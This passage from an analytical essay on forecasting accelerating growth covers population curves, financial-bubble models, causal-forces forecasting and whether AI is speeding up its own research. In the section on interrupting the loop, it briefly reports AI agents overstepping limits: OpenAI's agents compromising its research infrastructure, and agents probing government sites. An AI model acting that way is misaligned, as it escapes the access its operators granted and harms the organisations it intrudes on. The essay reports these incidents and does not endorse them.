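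Software is also only one part of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold. On those figures, software supplies about 42% of the growth in effective computing power, so 11% faster software progress would speed up overall progress by 4% to 5%, too little to detect in the existing data. Claude's help with other work would add to this, but the example shows how much a gain can shrink before it reaches overall progress.

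*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a delay between an improvement in AI and the extra research that results from it. Researchers have to test, train and deploy a new system before it can help them, and some of the potential gain may be lost in the process. Work that Claude led in August would therefore mostly affect later models.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

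Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening. In their main calculation, covered in the last section, each point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself, while staff estimates imply a rise of 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues also outline another way to estimate the gain. Estimates from 2023 imply that a one-point improvement is worth about as much as having 16% to 35% more AI researchers of the previous quality. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them, which no company publishes. That share would have to be between half and all of the budget to meet the threshold, but they think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.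 By this method the loop falls well short of the threshold, although the 2023 estimates are old and combine two separate studies.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside assessment of whether AI had sped up progress inside a leading AI company. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

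This is the strongest evidence so far that all the links are working. It can be consistent with Epoch's steadier trend, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR studied one company and included models only that company could use.

Diario Popular reports two reasons the effect may be overstated. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Cunningham and colleagues think "narrow" abilities of this kind are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. In that case, a company could make very rapid progress in coding and mathematics without comparable gains elsewhere.

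The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the view that computing power limits research. The table shows how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to produce each speed-up, calculated from the same figures as the example above.

| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up due to AI | Productivity gain needed if labour contributes a third of research effort | If it contributes two-thirds |
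|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 2.7 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 3.0 | 4.8 | 110 | 10 |

If labour contributes a third, the central estimate requires a twentyfold gain, more than the highest gain any employee reported in October. If it contributes two-thirds, the required gain is close to the fourfold gain that staff reported in March. So either METR's central estimate is too high, or more and better researchers can make up for limited computing power more than the lower labour share implies. These figures also leave out any computing power that AI might save by helping people choose better experiments.

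Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but withholding the details makes the most important measurement of the loop almost impossible to check.

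Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace of progress does not by itself make growth keep accelerating. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity but never raises it further. Suppose also that research effort otherwise triples each year, computing power doesn't hold researchers back, and each doubling of software efficiency makes new ideas twice as hard to find. Software progress would be twice as fast at first, but after six months it would be only 40% faster than before, and after a year only 20%, because the extra discoveries make the next ones harder. Software would end up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, growing at the old rate.

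To keep software progress at double the old rate, research effort would have to grow ninefold each year instead of threefold. If staff and computing power only tripled, AI would have to triple researchers' productivity every year, and growth would still be exponential, only faster. McCandlish reports that METR thinks development could, by default, accelerate further. Further acceleration would require still larger gains from each new generation of models.

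Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether this is true depends on the definition. As Cunningham and colleagues note, some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which AI clearly does. Anthropic's June article uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor without people, and the company's figures for August show no work being done entirely without people.

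### Interrupting the loop by decision

People can also stop the loop while every part of it still works. OpenAI shut down its model-training service on 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest model class, went to testing safety and security improvements.

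On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of that decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

A restriction on one company could have a similar effect on the industry. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by a single company would mainly change which company was ahead, and that a meaningful pause would require several leading developers to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. By September, Anthropic's Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowing and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn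 (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Local opposition can also slow the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year. Anyone who fits a curve to data from late 2026 will have to allow for such decisions, because a safety pause or a shortage of chips could cause a few slow months even if AI was making researchers much faster.

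## What knowledge of a cause adds to a forecast

The table answers the five questions from the first section for the main cases.

| Projection | Quantity fitted | Loop claimed | Evidence apart from the curve | Do the links still hold? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | Larger populations cooperate better and raise more children | None | No, births had long been falling in industrial countries | Growth soon stopped accelerating |
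| Kremer, 1993 | World population | More people, more ideas, more people | Isolated regions and the tools of small societies (mixed) | More ideas, but no longer more births | Growth had already peaked in 1963 |
| Roodman, 2020 | Gross world product | Output pays for technology, capital and people | Research productivity, which implies much slower acceleration | Output no longer raises population | Growth below the curve since the 1980s |
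| Stine, 1961 | Top vehicle speed | Knowledge and better management shorten development | None | Nobody measured them | Speed levelled off after Apollo |
| *The Economist*, 2006 | Razor blades | None | None | – | A few razors have six or seven blades |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing power per dollar | Better computers help to design better computers | Design software and transistor physics, which explain growth but not acceleration | Partly | Still growing, no longer accelerating |
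| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | Length of tasks AI can complete | AI speeds up AI research, as an addition to the curve | None for the rate at which doublings shorten | Unknown | Too early to tell |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | No single curve | Better AI does more AI research | Estimates of r near 1, and METR's review of Anthropic | Getting stronger, perhaps not strong enough | Too early to tell |

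Growth has stopped accelerating in each of the first six rows, although five of the six projections included some kind of feedback loop. Naming a loop evidently does not make a forecast reliable. The table is a biased sample, since people remember a forecast of infinite population better than a modest one that came true. For example, the US Air Force's 1953 curve of vehicle speed correctly predicted when satellites would arrive.

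No forecaster in the table measured every link of a feedback loop, found that all of them held, projected the curve and then waited until the forecast date. These cases therefore don't directly test the claim that knowing the mechanism improves forecasts of accelerating growth. Support for that claim has to come from argument and from experience with more ordinary forecasts.

### Why a cause should matter more near a singularity

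Many curves fit the same past data but differ sharply near a singularity. Someone who knows the feedback loop driving the growth knows what else to measure, and may see a link in that loop fail before the curve bends.

The cases strongly support the premises about curves. Taagepera's two population curves stayed within 0.8% of each other until 1900, though only one of them explodes. Even a forecaster with the right equation faces a similar problem in choosing the date. Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date an uncertainty of 5.5 years. If B is exactly 1 and two forecasters disagree only about the date, by 5.5 years, their population figures differ by 11% fifty years before the earlier date, by 55% ten years before it, and by a factor of 6.5 one year before it.

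Errors in the growth rate do much less damage to exponential forecasts than to faster-than-exponential ones. Income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and economists still disagree about why. Someone who had projected 2% growth in 1900 would have done well without knowing the cause. Even a projection of 2.2% instead of 2% would have been off by only about a fifth after a century. So not knowing the cause of a trend need not do much harm to a forecast if errors build up slowly.

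The premise about early warning is harder to assess. The world population growth rate peaked in 1963, but population did not fall below the doomsday curve until about 1993, so anyone watching the growth rate would have had thirty years' warning. That warning required no theory, because the growth rate is calculated from the population curve. Knowledge of the loop would have added an earlier warning by directing attention to births, which had begun to fall in some countries more than a century before 1960. The baby boom had made that warning look less certain by 1960.

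### Links that change as growth speeds up

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to distrust relationships measured in the past. Economists had estimated how unemployment responded to inflation and used the results to advise governments. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high, firms and workers come to expect it and adjust the wages they agree on, so unemployment no longer responds as it did before. The original estimate may have been accurate, but it described how people behaved under the earlier policy.

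If Galor and Weil are right that faster technological change altered how parents responded to income, the link from income to births failed in a similar way without any change of policy. The Lucas critique is therefore especially serious for super-exponential forecasts, because if growth keeps accelerating, people will live in conditions that nobody has experienced, and their past behaviour will be a weaker guide.

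Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits their choices, because these should change less than their habits do. For population, that would mean modelling why parents want children instead of recording how many they have at each level of income. This is better in principle, but economists have several competing explanations of the fall in fertility, and a forecaster in 1960 would have had to pick one.

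The philosopher Daniel Steel has studied a related problem in biology and social science. Researchers who test a chemical on rats can infer whether it harms people if it works the same way in both species, but if they already knew exactly how it worked in people, they would have little need for the rat tests. Steel's solution is to compare only the steps where the two species are likely to differ. Late steps are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it affects later steps.

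Births per woman are a late step in the population loop, so a forecaster who watched them would have noticed the change whether schooling, women's wages or contraception had caused it. Researchers can compare rats with people today, but a forecaster cannot examine a future population. The forecaster can only check the late steps now and keep checking them.

### Several causes for one curve

People can easily find a cause for a curve after seeing it. World population roughly followed a hyperbola with B near 1 until about 1960, and the cases include three explanations for this: von Foerster's coalitions, Kremer's inventors, and interactions between pairs of people in Bellina and colleagues' model.

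These explanations differ in what they imply beyond the growth curve. Kremer's prediction about isolated regions has some support, while the model based on pairs makes births rise too quickly with population. The ease of inventing causes is therefore a reason to ignore untested causes, but not all causes.

A bigger problem is that one cause can also produce several curves. Lee's and Kremer's models share a cause, but only Kremer's has a singularity. Knowing that a feedback loop exists therefore does little to show which curve growth will follow. Choosing between the curves requires measuring how strongly each link in the loop responds.

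### Tests on ordinary series

Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, tested whether a rough idea of the cause improves ordinary forecasts. They used annual economic and demographic data from the M-Competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods. For each series, they recorded only which way the underlying forces pushed it, without building a causal model. "Growth" forces push a series up whatever its recent movement, as when a firm is trying to increase its sales in a good market. "Opposing" forces push against the latest movement, as when a company with too much stock cuts its orders.

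Armstrong and Collopy used 99 rules to blend four simple extrapolations, and 23 of the rules relied on knowledge of the cause. They made forecasts with and without that knowledge and compared both with data they had held back. The table gives the median error for forecasts six years ahead.

| Series | Number | Error without causal forces | Error with causal forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces clear | 79 | 14.3% | 12.3% |
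| Forces unclear | 25 | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| All | 104 | 14.3% | 12.5% |

Across all the series, the information cut the error by 12% six years ahead but only about 4% one year ahead. It helped only when the forces were clear, and made the forecasts slightly worse when they were unclear, though that difference was not statistically significant.

A simpler rule, which forecasts no change when a trend runs against the forces acting on it, gave larger gains where it applied. For the 20 series with such trends, the rule reduced the median error six years ahead from 19.9% to 11.9%. Armstrong and Collopy then tried it on Navy staffing, product sales, Chinese epidemics and a further set of economic and demographic series, where it cut long-range errors by about 43%. Contrary trends accounted for about a fifth of the economic forecasts, so the gain across all of those forecasts was just under 9%.

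Some of this evidence is less about causes than it seems. For the epidemics, Armstrong and Collopy used the curve itself, deciding that the forces had changed direction once the trend in cases began to weaken. Excluding the epidemics does not change the 43%, however. They also judged the forces in the M-Competition series themselves, years after the data ended, so they may have known what happened next in some of them.

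None of these tests covers accelerating growth. Armstrong and Collopy classified each series as growing by fixed amounts or by fixed percentages, with no category for a rising percentage, and their forecasts reached at most six years ahead. But we can apply their rule to the growth rate in the 1960 population data. The growth rate had been rising, while falling fertility in richer countries tended to lower it. Under the rule, we would therefore forecast no change in the growth rate, which gives the exponential forecast that was more accurate than the doomsday formula for 1970, 1980 and 1990. This test relies partly on hindsight, but applying the rule requires knowing only the direction of a force, not its size or timing.

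Another approach is to split a series into parts that respond to different forces, as demographers do with births and deaths. Armstrong (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, reports that this cut forecast error by more than half in nine series that fully or partly met the conditions for using it. It made little difference in three series that did not meet them. The success of the UN's 1957 projection is at least consistent with these findings.

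Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, find that knowledge of the subject helps most when the trend is strong and the forecast reaches far ahead. Both conditions apply to most of the projections in the first table. But the knowledge also has to be good, and the series has to be regular enough to show a pattern.

A full causal model can forecast less accurately than simple extrapolation, even if it describes the causes correctly. As Armstrong and Collopy point out, the forecaster has to identify the causal variables, collect data on them, estimate their effects and then forecast the variables themselves. That last step can be harder than forecasting the original quantity. For example, someone who knew the exact value of r would still need to forecast the supply of chips and the number of researchers to predict when AI progress would accelerate. It may often be better to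 use simple extrapolation for the forecast and the causal model to decide when to stop extrapolating.

### Predicting the end of financial bubbles

Financial markets offer many chances to test curves that grow faster than exponentially, whereas the world has only one population and one economy. Didier Sornette, who also worked on the population and carbon dioxide curves, has spent decades fitting super-exponential curves to the prices of shares, metals and currencies. His group tries to predict when a bubble will end.

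The proposed loop is herding, in which traders copy each other's purchases and drive the price further up. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2011) explains how this produces acceleration. Investors stay only if the price is rising fast enough to compensate them for the risk of a crash. If a crash would cost them 20% and has a 1% chance of happening tomorrow, they need a rise of about 0.2% tomorrow. As herding makes a crash more likely, the price has to rise faster.

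The expected price p before the crash then follows

ln p = a − b(t_c − t)^m + c(t_c − t)^m · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

where t_c is the date when the bubble ends and m, which lies between zero and one, determines how sharply growth accelerates. The last term adds swings that get shorter as t_c approaches. If m is 0.5 and there are no swings, the daily growth rate doubles between 100 and 25 days before t_c, and doubles again by about six days before it. At t_c the growth rate is infinite but the price is not, so the formula avoids the impossible quantity in the population forecast.

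It also has seven adjustable numbers. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues object to fitting so many to noisy prices, and *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024) also warns of overfitting. Laloux and colleagues also describe a failed forecast that earlier accounts had left out. This kind of analysis had pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of May 1995, and one of the group spent $1 million of his fund's money on options that would pay off if it happened, but there was no crash. Supporters were by then citing a successful forecast of the market fall of October 1997, but one success in at least two attempts is very little evidence.

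To avoid this kind of selective reporting, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) sealed their forecasts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, which was an improvement on fitting old crashes. They published a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text, and revealed the document itself about six months later.

The first round covered four assets. Brazilian shares and gold stopped rising rapidly within the forecast windows. A European bond index had already slowed one or two months before the forecast, and cotton fell by 12% but then recovered, so it was unclear whether its bubble had ended. Whether the Brazilian forecast succeeded depends on what counts as the end of a bubble, because growth stopped inside the window but the largest fall, of 11%, came about two weeks after the window closed. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged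 that they had not defined success precisely in advance.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) sealed a second round of forecasts on seven assets. In a third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25 of them. They later graded the dates with a score they called "somewhat subjective". Fifteen dates received the best score, five the middle one and three the worst, and two had no score.

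Many of these successes may reflect a single fall across markets, because about 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data in the analysis. The wider forecast windows also included the day of the last data for 23 of the 25 assets, so an immediate correction counted in the forecasts' favour. Even if the 23 graded forecasts had been independent and each had an even chance of the best score, 15 or more would receive it about one time in ten. The overall result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how likely a forecast was to get the best score by chance.

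A more direct test of the mechanism is whether the fitted curve ever falls before t_c. If the curve shows investors' reward for the risk of a crash, the expected price can never fall before then, because the risk is never negative. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) reports that the fitted curve fell at times in 18 of 30 earlier cases. Sornette and colleagues called this point "well taken and convincing", but suggested that some bubbles might not obey the condition. The mechanism would then no longer justify using the curve for those bubbles.

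Brée and Joseph also examined 11 crashes on the Hong Kong stock market. Only seven had parameters for the acceleration and the swings that fell within the range supporters had claimed. In earlier studies of eight Hong Kong crashes, researchers had moved the start of the bubble later for four of them, by two months to about three years. Some of these changes had a good reason, such as a long period of steady prices, but choosing the start date gives researchers another way to improve the fit.

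False alarms are another problem. Sornette and Johansen say in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that false alarms are hard to avoid because of the nature of bubbles. In the model, a crash is only a risk, and the bubble can end without one. This is a reasonable account of markets, but it means few outcomes would count against the forecast. By the group's own count, only 25 of 49 exceptionally large market falls followed bubbles of this kind, while 22 came from outside events.

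Sornette names a feedback loop, herding, but his forecasts still rest mostly on the shape of the price curve, because his group infers herding from the price. The group lists imitation, option hedging and trend-following among the possible feedbacks, and the price alone cannot show which is at work. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which examines whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes a newer method that adds measures of sentiment and hype. This comes closer to observing a link in the loop separately, though the method may still overfit past data. The sealed forecasts provide some evidence about fitted curves, but little about how well a forecaster could do with independent measurements of herding.

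### What a measurement of a link is worth

Suppose two models fit the past equally well. In one, a feedback loop drives the growth and is still working, and the other has no loop. A forecaster gives each model a 50% chance. Someone then measures a link in the loop, and the result is four times as likely under the first model as under the second. The measurement raises the first model's probability from 50% to 80%.

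If 50 of 100 such situations have a working loop, and the result appears in 80% of the cases with a loop and 20% of those without, it appears in 40 cases with a loop and 10 without. The probability of a working loop, given the result, is therefore 40 out of 50, or 80%. By contrast, finding that both models also fit a smoother version of the same data leaves the probability at 50%.

The result depends on how likely the forecaster thought the loop was before the measurement. If they had given it only a 10% chance, the same measurement would raise that to 31%. Someone who thinks nearly all claims of explosive growth are wrong can accept the measurement and still doubt the forecast.

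A loop also works only if every link holds. If it has three links, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. A forecaster who carefully measures the easiest link and assumes that the others hold will be overconfident.

Evidence that the loop holds today does not show that it will last until the singularity. Suppose it has an 80% chance of holding now and a 5% chance of breaking in each later year. The chance that it is still intact is then 48% after ten years and 29% after twenty. Forecasters can keep the forecast up to date only by repeating the measurement, which is a reason to prefer links that they can check easily.

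Most real measurements are much weaker evidence than the one in the example. Davidson and Houlden estimate r for AI software research at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose this is a 95% range with normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale, and the true value is either 1.3, which would make the software loop accelerate, or 0.8, which would not. An estimate of 1.2 is then only about 1.3 times as likely in the first case, so it raises the probability of acceleration from 50% to 56%. If a study found the same value with half the uncertainty, it would raise the probability to 73% instead.
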